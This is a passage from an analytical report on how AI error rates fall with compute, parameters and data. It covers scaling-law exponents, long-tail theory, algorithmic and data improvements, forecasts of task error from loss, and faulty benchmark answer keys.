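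Training compute depends on both the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, so the exponent for error in compute can differ from the exponent in parameters. If every model in a series trains on the same data, compute grows in proportion to N and the two exponents are equal. If the data grows in proportion to N, compute grows as N² and the exponent in compute is half as large. For the Qwen2.5 probes, a tenfold cut in error takes a model about 35,000 times as large, which requires about 35,000 times the compute if the data is fixed and about 1.2 billion times if it grows with the model. Chu and colleagues used one training recipe for all sizes, so their exponents in compute are probably close to those in parameters, provided the fixed data is enough for the larger models.

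Krajewski and colleagues measured how fast error falls with parameters, tokens and compute. For ARC-Easy, the exponents were 0.375 in parameters and 0.381 in tokens. When a compute budget is split optimally between the two, the compute exponent is ab/(a + b), which gives 0.189, close to the 0.184 they fitted directly. For GSM8K, the exponent in parameters was 0.82. Mistaking this for the compute exponent would imply that the next nine takes 17 times the compute, whereas the direct fit gives 480 times.

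### What the exponents imply for one nine

The table converts the measured exponents into multiples. The last column shows how many tenfold cuts in error (or in loss, for the first three rows) the measurements cover.

| Measurement | Resource | Exponent | Multiple per tenfold cut | Tenfold cuts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model loss, 2020 | Training compute | 0.050 | 10^20 | about 0.5 |
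| Reducible loss, Chinchilla, 2022 | Training compute | 0.154 | 3 million | less than 1 |
| Reducible loss, 2024 refit | Training compute | 0.178 | 400,000 | less than 1 |
| ImageNet error | Computation per pass | 0.11 | 10^9 | about 0.5 |
| ImageNet error | Training hardware | 0.07 | 10^14 | about 0.5 |
| Twelve benchmarks, median (range) | Training compute | 0.185 (0.129–0.373) | 250,000 (480–55 million) | less than 0.1 to 0.8 |
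| GSM8K, Pythia, one attempt | Training compute | 0.121, above a floor | 180 million | less than 0.1 |
| GSM8K, Pythia, 10,000 attempts | Training compute | 0.375 | 460 | at most 1.9 |
| Safety probes, Qwen2.5 | Parameters | 0.22 | 35,000 | 0.5 |
| Per-step error in images, text | Parameters | 0.360 | 600 | 0.7 |
| Per-step error in images, curves | Parameters | 0.340 | 870 | 0.6 |

At α = 0.12, one more nine takes about 200 million (10^8.3) times the compute, but at α = 0.08 it takes about 3 trillion (10^12.5) times. The two exponents would be hard to tell apart in a typical experiment. Over a 100-fold range of compute, error falls by 42% at α = 0.12 and by 31% at α = 0.08.

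The published exponents have uncertainty of this size. Schaeffer and colleagues give the single-attempt exponent as 0.121 in their text but about 0.15 in a chart caption, and the higher value would lower the multiple from 180 million to about 5 million. Wu and Wei report an exponent of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.02. Within one standard error, the required growth in model size ranges from about 15,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

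A new task may not follow a smooth curve at all. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the trend. Krajewski and colleagues had more regular results, but they held the training recipe fixed, used established benchmarks and left out runs that scored close to chance. They also found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. Below that amount, a developer cannot tell which exponent applies.

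## Why does error fall as a power law, and can the exponent be improved?

Error can fall as a power law when a few situations in the data are common, most are rare, and a model learns the common ones first. The exponent then depends on how quickly the frequencies fall off in the data, which would explain why measured exponents vary so much from task to task.

### The long tail

In many kinds of data, an item's frequency is close to a power of its rank. The best-known case is Zipf's law for the frequencies of words. Suppose the situations a model can face are ranked from most to least common, and the kth turns up with probability

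p(k) = c · k^(−(1+s))

where c makes the probabilities add up to one and s sets how thin the tail is. If a model handles the n most common situations perfectly and fails on all the others, its error is the total probability of the others. An integral gives a good approximation to this sum:

error ≈ (c/s) · n^(−s)

The error is a power law in the number of situations mastered, and each nine multiplies that number by 10^(1/s). With s = 1, c is about 0.61, and the numbers are:

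| Error | Situations mastered | Rarest of them turns up once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 59 cases |
| 1% | 61 | 6,100 cases |
| 0.1% | 608 | 608,000 cases |

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner that memorises every labelled item and fails only on items it has never seen. An item with probability p appears about once in 1/p examples. If the nth most common item has probability proportional to n^(−(1+s)), the learner needs an amount of data proportional to n^(1+s) to reach it. The error after D examples is therefore proportional to D^(−s/(1+s)).

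Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same reasoning to the loss of neural networks. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills, or "quanta", that a network either has or lacks each one, and that it learns the most frequently used skills first. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, parameters grow in proportion to n. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so it grows as n^(2+s), and the exponent for compute is s/(2+s). With s = 1, each additional nine takes 10 times the parameters, 100 times the data and 1,000 times the compute.

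To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a Zipf law. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted power law. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia language models. Loss on a few tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which fits the theory only if predicting one token can depend on several skills.

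*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify the skills only after training, and that many of these skills have no clear meaning to people. It also criticises the theory for treating skills as independent when some build on others.

The theory predicts that if the exponent in parameters is s, the exponent in data should be s/(1+s). Among earlier measurements, the original Chinchilla fit comes fairly close, with 0.28 for data against a predicted 0.25. But the 2024 refit gives 0.37 against a predicted 0.26, and Krajewski and colleagues' ARC-Easy fit gives 0.38 against a predicted 0.27. In these last two fits, the exponents for parameters and data are almost equal.

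*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a possible reason. Learning time is inversely proportional to a skill's frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method. If every skill takes about the same time to learn, the exponent for training steps rises from s/(1+s) to s. Rare skills may therefore slow real training less than the basic theory assumes.

Other frequency distributions give other curves. Hutter found that if there are finitely many situations, all equally common, the error falls exponentially with the amount of data, D. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. With infinitely many situations, the error cannot keep falling faster than about 1/D, so in this model each additional nine takes at least about ten times the data.

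### Geometry and the statistics of text

A rival account treats learning as fitting a smooth function over the space of possible inputs. A larger network can divide that space more finely, but if the data vary in d independent directions, halving the distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derive an exponent of about 4/d for how loss falls with parameter count. With d = 20, a tenfold cut in loss takes 100,000 times as many parameters. They confirmed the relationship in artificial problems where they could vary d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) connects this dimension to the spectrum of the data, which describes how the variation is divided between stronger and weaker patterns.

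Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted exponents for language models from two measurable properties of text:

- The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√P, so a model can make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
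- The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as a model uses more context, as n^(−γ).

Together these make the reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)). The theory predicted data exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short AI-written stories, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Models trained from scratch on each collection matched the predictions within the margin of error. The experiments tested the theory only for dependencies across a few tens of tokens, whereas current models use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

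Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponent on a given dataset and differ only in the constant. They expect shallow networks to have worse exponents, and they don't rule out that some undiscovered architecture has a better one.

### Do better algorithms change the exponent?

If the data alone set the exponent, Ord is right that better algorithms lower only the constant in front of the power law. Lu (2026) argues similarly in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that efficiency gains reduce the resources needed to move along the scaling law without changing the law itself.

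The standard estimate of algorithmic progress also rests on this assumption. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They also tried models in which the exponents change over time, and concluded in an appendix that such changes contributed very little. But some of these models predicted held-out results almost as well as the main model, so the historical data cannot settle whether the exponents changed.

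Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion through controlled experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained three families of models at a range of sizes and measured how quickly reducible loss fell with compute. The families were LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017; an early version of the Transformer, which replaced LSTMs; and a modern Transformer.

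| Model family | Exponent | Compute multiple per tenfold cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 6 × 10^10 |

Switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved the exponent, so the benefit grows with scale. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Later changes to the Transformer barely changed the exponent, and most of them reduced compute by less than a factor of two.

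Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the switch to Transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to about 36,000-fold.

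These results suggest that most improvements change only the constant, but at least one change of architecture also improved the exponent. Developers can make that improvement only once. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with a slightly simpler Transformer. Forecasters who extend the historical rate of algorithmic progress may therefore count the growing benefit of one old invention as a series of new ones.

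*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated research could discover much better algorithms, but there would be no large jump in capability until developers had built up the compute.

### Pruning the training data

Changing the data can also improve the exponent. If most random examples repeat what a model has already learned, a developer can discard them and train on the rest. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this approach for the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard and informative, and those far from it are easy and mostly redundant.

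If the developer keeps a fixed share of the pool, choosing the hardest examples, the error falls quickly at first and then returns to the original power law. The error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept if that share shrinks as the pool grows. Sorscher and colleagues also got error to fall faster than a power law in experiments with image classifiers on three standard datasets.

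However, the theory counts only the examples kept, and the pool they come from has to grow much faster. The ranking by difficulty also has to be nearly perfect. If it relies on a boundary 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and the power law returns. On ImageNet, most rankings performed poorly, and the better ones let the researchers discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning by scores generally fails when it keeps 30% or less of the data, which would rule it out as a way to beat the power law.

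Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, measured error as a function of the size of the whole pool of examples. For a linear classifier with an ideal ranking, keeping only the hardest examples raises the exponent from 0.5 to 1, so each nine takes a pool 10 times as large instead of 100 times. Error still follows a power law, but the number of examples kept stays fixed as the pool grows, so the added compute goes to searching the pool rather than to training.

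For language models, the benefit of pruning depends on the difficulty of the questions. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) compares published results for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 56.7% of the problems after further training on 1,000 selected examples, compared with 53.3% after training on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, however, models did better with more data. Scores rose from 28% with 1,000 examples to 52% with 10,000 and 65% with a million, although these examples came from different collections. Later nines depend on the hard cases that remain, so the result on the hardest questions is more relevant to reliability.

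Filtering pretraining data can become a disadvantage with larger models and longer training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample when they trained for long enough. They predict that for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, leaving the data unfiltered may become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP.

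Other experiments support a less extreme conclusion. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that strict filtering with repeated passes over the text was more efficient for small German models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that unique unfiltered text beat repeated, strictly filtered text, but suggests that a moderate filter would probably beat both. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) explains that the best filter depends on the compute budget because good text is scarce and quickly loses value when repeated. A strict filter can therefore improve the constant at small scale but flatten the curve at large scale.

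### Data improvements and model improvements

Patel and Han (2026) compared progress from better data with progress from better models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public model recipe and a public text collection, trained combinations of them, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, the data improvements were worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the model improvements a 3.7-fold increase. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent.

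Multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years. At the median exponent of 0.185 from Krajewski and colleagues' benchmarks, that gain would roughly halve the error, or add 0.3 nines. The figure for models is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes after the first Transformers brought only modest gains.

Patel and Han warn that the data gains may shrink in larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think efficiency understates the value of work on models, because much of that work made very large training runs possible. We cannot tell from a gain measured at one level of compute whether better data changed the constant or the exponent.

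### Data aimed at rare failures

A developer can also collect or write examples of the situations in which a model fails. In the basic long-tail model, this makes the compute multiple for each nine ten times smaller. Each nine cuts the total probability of the unlearned situations to a tenth, so random text contains a tenth as many examples of anything the model still has to learn. If the developer supplies a fixed number of examples of each new situation, data has to grow only in proportion to n, and compute as n² instead of n^(2+s). The compute multiple per nine then falls from 1,000 to 100 with s = 1, and from 100,000 to 10,000 with s = 0.5. The real reduction may be smaller, because the nearly equal exponents for parameters and data suggest that rarity slows ordinary training less than the long-tail model assumes.

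The general law also averages over everything a model might be asked, while a product may need reliability on only one task. Suppose a customer-service model fails on 1% of requests, and 20 recognisable kinds of request account for 90% of the failures. Training on examples of those 20 kinds could add a nine with very little compute.

With a Zipf tail, the number of new situations still multiplies with every nine. If frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, each nine adds the same number of new situations, so a developer who can supply examples of each one does the same amount of work for every nine. That constant amount of work per nine is Karpathy's rule, but his account of the work at Tesla does not establish that driving has such a thin tail.

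The developer also has to find the failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 attempts takes about 100,000 attempts to observe once, and a person or a program has to recognise it as a failure. With each additional nine, random testing takes ten times as many attempts to find the next failure, even if that failure is easy to fix.

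## Does task error follow pretraining loss?

Among models with similar pretraining and post-training, lower pretraining loss usually goes with lower task error. The relationship is irregular on many individual tasks, and it does not hold between models with very different amounts of reinforcement learning. Pretraining cannot reduce loss below the irreducible loss, so the task error a model would have at that loss determines how many nines pretraining can deliver.

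### Predicting error in two stages

Forecasters often predict a large model's task error in two stages. They train a series of small models and fit a curve for how loss falls with compute. They then test those models on a task and fit a second curve, the loss-to-error curve. The first curve converts the large model's compute into an expected loss, and the second converts that loss into an expected error.

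A common loss-to-error curve comes from Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here L is the loss and ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, which is roughly the error from guessing. The constants k and γ come from fitting the curve to data. Gadre and colleagues used the formula, with training runs that took a twentieth of the compute, to forecast the average error of two models on 17 tasks.

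To predict the benchmark accuracy of Llama 3, a family of models released in 2024, Meta's researchers first forecast the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the harder school science test, they extrapolated over a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's accuracy.

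Any mistake in the first stage carries over into the second. Krajewski and colleagues avoided this by fitting accuracy directly to compute.

### Error near the irreducible loss

The compute-to-loss curve has the form L = E + A · C^(−α), where E is the irreducible loss. Close to E, a smooth loss-to-error curve f is almost a straight line, so

error ≈ f(E) + s · A · C^(−α)

where f(E) is the error at the irreducible loss and s is the slope of the curve there. For the exponential curve, f(E) = ε − k · e^(−γE).

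If f(E), the task error at the irreducible loss E, is above zero, reliability cannot exceed −log₁₀ f(E) nines. If f(E) is zero, task error becomes proportional to reducible loss, and each additional nine multiplies compute by 10^(1/α), where α is the exponent for reducible loss. Task error may also reach zero at a loss higher than E, in which case a finite amount of compute removes every error and additional nines take less compute than the power law implies.

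The table compares four invented curves for a test with four answer choices, where guessing gives a 75% error rate. In each, reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.25, and one unit of compute gives 90% success. The first three columns use the exponential form with slightly different values of k, and the last uses an S-curve.

| Success rate | 5% error at the irreducible loss | Zero error at the irreducible loss | Zero error just above it | S-curve |
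|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | never | 13,000 | 50 | 35 |
| 99.9% | never | 130 million | 99 | never |

In the third column, the model stops making errors at 107 units of compute. The exponential formula gives a negative error beyond that, so it must stop applying before that point.

The S-curve is the most misleading of the four because its second nine takes only 35 times the compute, less than on any other curve, but getting from 1% error to 0.2% takes another 250,000-fold increase. The error never falls below 0.19%. A standard S-curve doesn't reach zero error at any finite loss, so it always implies a floor, although the floor may be tiny. Choosing this formula therefore assumes a limit to the number of nines, regardless of the data.

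All three outcomes can result from how a model turns probabilities into answers. Suppose a model assigns probability p to the right answer and samples its answer from its probabilities. Its error on the question is 1 − p and its loss is −ln p. These are nearly equal when p is close to one, so error falls in proportion to loss. If the model instead always gives its most probable answer, its error on the question is zero once p passes one half, when its loss is still 0.69.

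Errors in the training text can set a floor on task error. If the text answers a question wrongly one time in 20, a perfect predictor of that text gives wrong answers a 5% probability, and a model that samples its answers from those probabilities fails 5% of the time. Always choosing the most probable answer removes this floor, unless most of the text repeats the same misconception, in which case the model gets that question wrong every time.

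The exponents in earlier experiments fit the middle case, in which error is proportional to reducible loss. The 2024 refit of the Chinchilla data gives an exponent of 0.178 for reducible loss, and the median exponent for task error on Krajewski and colleagues' twelve benchmarks is 0.185. But the two figures come from different models and training text, and the exponents for single benchmarks vary widely, so the match may be a coincidence.

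Researchers also don't know the irreducible loss well enough to tell the cases apart. The estimate is 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the refit. Suppose error on a task follows the second curve in the table and reaches zero at a loss of 1.69. If the irreducible loss is also 1.69, more compute can keep adding nines without limit, but if it is 1.82, the error levels off at 9%, or about one nine.

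Average loss on general text is also a crude guide to performance on any one task. The answer to 17 × 24 is always 408, so a model's loss on those digits can fall to zero even though its average loss cannot. This is a good reason to measure loss on a task's answers instead, as Meta did.

### How many tasks follow a smooth curve?

Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over many tasks, and averaging hides a lot of irregular behaviour. Lourie and colleagues went back to the 46 individual tasks in that study. The 39% that followed a predictable curve amount to 18 tasks. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

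- inverse, where performance gets worse as loss falls
- nonmonotonic, where it changes direction
- noisy, where it improves but with large scatter
- trendless, where it does not change systematically
- breakthrough, where it improves suddenly after a long flat stretch

A compute multiple per nine is of little use for any of these groups. On a breakthrough task, for instance, the error rates of small models don't indicate how quickly error will fall once it starts falling.

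The curve also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on the C4 web pages with models trained on RedPajama, a broader open collection. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss. C4 contains little code, so these models probably had a high loss on code without being any worse at everyday English. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which set of models seemed better for a given loss.

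Small differences in method can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that both Gadre's team and a second team had used, and the two teams' results showed clearly different trends on three of those tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the second team's. One difference in method was that Gadre's team offered fewer answer choices.

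The 39% figure is based on models from two academic projects with at most about 7 billion parameters, so it is not the chance that a forecast for a leading model will succeed. Some trends may also appear only over a wider range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second team's results because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend was visible in the first team's results, which covered a wider range. *Understanding emergent abilities of language models from the loss perspective* (Du et al., 2024) also reports that performance becomes predictable only once loss falls below a certain threshold.

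A forecaster therefore has to fit the curve separately for each task, using models that are already good enough at the task for a trend to show.

### Why accuracy can separate from loss

Multiple-choice tests make task error harder to predict from pretraining loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this to the wrong answers. Loss on a question depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, but accuracy depends on whether it assigns a higher probability to any wrong option.

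An invented example shows how task error and pretraining loss can move in opposite directions. The percentages are probabilities among everything the model could write next, so they add up to much less than 100%.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4% | 8% |
| Wrong answer 1 | 3% | 9% |
| Wrong answer 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong answer 3 | 1% | 1% |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.22 | 2.53 |
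| Correct answer's share of the four options | 40% | 40% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer, which lowers its loss by 0.69. But the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises even more, so the model now gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how often this matters using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute within each family. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they instead used the correct answer's share of the total probability given to the available options, this held for 40% of questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed similar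 patterns.

Earlier work had suggested that progress would look smoother if answers were scored on a finer scale than right or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities a model assigns. It did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. They suggest that forecasters could also model how those probabilities change with compute.

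These results concern individual questions, and much of the irregularity cancels out in an average over thousands of them. The split of probability among wrong options also stops affecting accuracy once the correct answer has more than half of the probability among the choices, because no other option can then have more. At high accuracy, most questions meet this condition. The remaining failures are mostly questions where a wrong option still has more probability than the right one. Later nines depend on those questions, where loss on the correct answer is the least reliable predictor of whether the model answers correctly.

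### Forecasts that worked

Some two-stage forecasts have been accurate despite these problems. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of small models with about 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Like Meta, they used a loss specific to each task as the intermediate step. On four multiple-choice tasks, they predicted the accuracy of both targets to within two percentage points. The forecasts were less accurate on tasks where scores fluctuated more between training checkpoints.

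The conditions were favourable because the small and large models had the same design and similar training data, and the researchers chose the intermediate loss to suit the task. Under these conditions, loss is a useful guide to ordinary benchmark scores.

A forecast that is accurate to within two percentage points is much less useful for predicting nines. If a model's true success rate is 70%, the forecast will put its error rate between 28% and 32%, a range of less than 0.1 nines. If the true rate is 99%, the forecast could be anywhere from 97% to 100%, or from 1.5 nines to infinitely many. To predict the error rate at three nines to within a factor of two, a forecaster would have to predict the success rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

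### Small changes in loss at the frontier

The relationship is harder to test in the most capable models, because their developers change the data, the architecture and the later training all at once. Among the 13 OpenAI models in Pachocki's figures, the one that began producing new mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which is about 10% lower.

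Task error can fall faster than reducible loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 got 30% of them wrong and GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, so the error fell by a factor of 2.2. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 had 0.91. The irreducible loss must be below 0.76, because a later model reached that level, so the reducible part fell by at most a factor of 1.5 (from 0.23 to 0.15).

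Error on MMLU therefore fell faster than reducible loss on OpenAI's code. This is evidence against simple proportionality over that range, and it would fit an S-curve or a curve that reaches zero early. It gives little evidence about what happens at 99% accuracy and above. The comparison is also rough, because the loss was measured on code rather than exam questions, and the two models may have been trained differently after pretraining.

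Nobody seems to have known the shape of the curve in advance. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction of this kind, but it isn't tied to a specific task or error rate.

Part of OpenAI's curve may also reflect a change in units. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each prediction covers more text, and an equally good model has a higher loss per token. For example, if they were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would be equivalent to 0.86 in GPT-4's units. That would be a substantial improvement on GPT-4's 0.91, although the uncorrected figures show almost none.

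Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, covering its models from Claude 1 onwards. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a Claude model and a GPT model with the same loss figure could have very different task errors. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights.

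### Reinforcement learning moves the curve

Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The comparison of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 is extended here to a fourth OpenAI model, o1. The losses below come from *Anthropic和OpenAI吵AI限速的事，本质上是在争啥呢？* (慢速开箱, 2026), which attributes them to Kaplan's article. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

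| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores higher. o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and reason at length before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. So lower loss still helps when later training is similar, but in this comparison reinforcement learning and reasoning raised scores more than the improvement in pretraining did.

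According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could change the training method in ways that raise the loss but leave the model just as capable. A loss-to-error curve fitted before such a change would overestimate the new model's error.

Ivanov has estimated how much models improve over time at a fixed loss. The data cover 19 reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite of many benchmarks, from the model's release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on.

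The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

The release date in this formula stands for everything that improved over time apart from loss, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Nineteen models over 18 months is also a small sample. But the analysis weakens one criticism of OpenAI's figures, that loss on code exaggerates recent progress because newer models train on more code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice made little difference to the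 result.

If about half of progress happens at a fixed loss, the relationship between loss and task error changes from year to year. An error floor measured on pretrained models may then disappear after later training, which can teach a model to use knowledge it already has. But gains from reinforcement learning can also level off, as Khatri and colleagues found.

### Longer answers and the missing trend break

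Loss began to fall faster in 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and employs Cotra and Denain, expected general measures of ability to speed up as well. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changed pace at that time, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a possible explanation. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that uses 100,000 tokens of reasoning well can solve problems that another model with the same loss cannot. Improving this ability raises benchmark scores but barely changes pretraining loss. This explanation fits OpenAI's observation, which overfeed.news reports, that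 reasoning before answering does not lower a model's loss.

Kinniment and colleagues think the balance between better pretraining and better use of output tokens has varied among OpenAI's models. If so, better use of output tokens could have produced much of the improvement while loss was nearly flat, and better pretraining could have contributed more in 2026. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so they would show a steady rise in ability even as the source of the gains changed.

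METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its research reports. One way to test it would be to give every model the same low limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, scores under that limit should follow loss more closely and rise faster in 2026, while scores without the limit should continue on their earlier trend.

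## When measured error stops falling, is the limit in the model, the task or the test?

A plateau in measured error can come from a test that marks right answers wrong, a task that leaves out information the answer depends on, or the limits of a model and its training method. Researchers have ended several plateaus by correcting the test or changing the training recipe. The published evidence that the task itself sets the limit is weaker.

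The three causes respond to different changes:

| Source of the limit | What should lower the measured error | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Correcting the answer key, the grading or unclear questions | A better model |
| Task | Giving the model the missing information | A better model with the same prompt |
| Model or method | A larger model or a different training recipe | Correcting the test |

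### Wrong answers in the answer key

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions. A perfect model then scores 95%, or 1.3 nines. If a model's true error falls from 1% to 0.1%, a gain of one nine, its measured error falls only from about 6% to 5.1%.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for faulty questions in fifteen popular benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, describes ten stalls of cows and later refers to twenty. The table compares the models' average number of errors before and after these changes.

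| Benchmark | Questions | Average errors | Nines | Share of errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 300 → 273 | 18.8 → 4.3 | 1.2 → 1.8 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 → 274 | 10.1 → 5.2 | 1.5 → 1.7 | 48% |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 200 → 195 | 16.6 → 15.0 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 10% |

Faulty questions make a model look a full nine less reliable than it is only if they cause at least 90% of its measured errors. Their share of errors grows as models improve, because the number of faulty questions stays the same while real failures become rarer.

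The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models at the time of the study in January 2025, correctly worked out that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The cleaning could miss faulty questions, since nobody inspected a question if every model agreed with the answer key.

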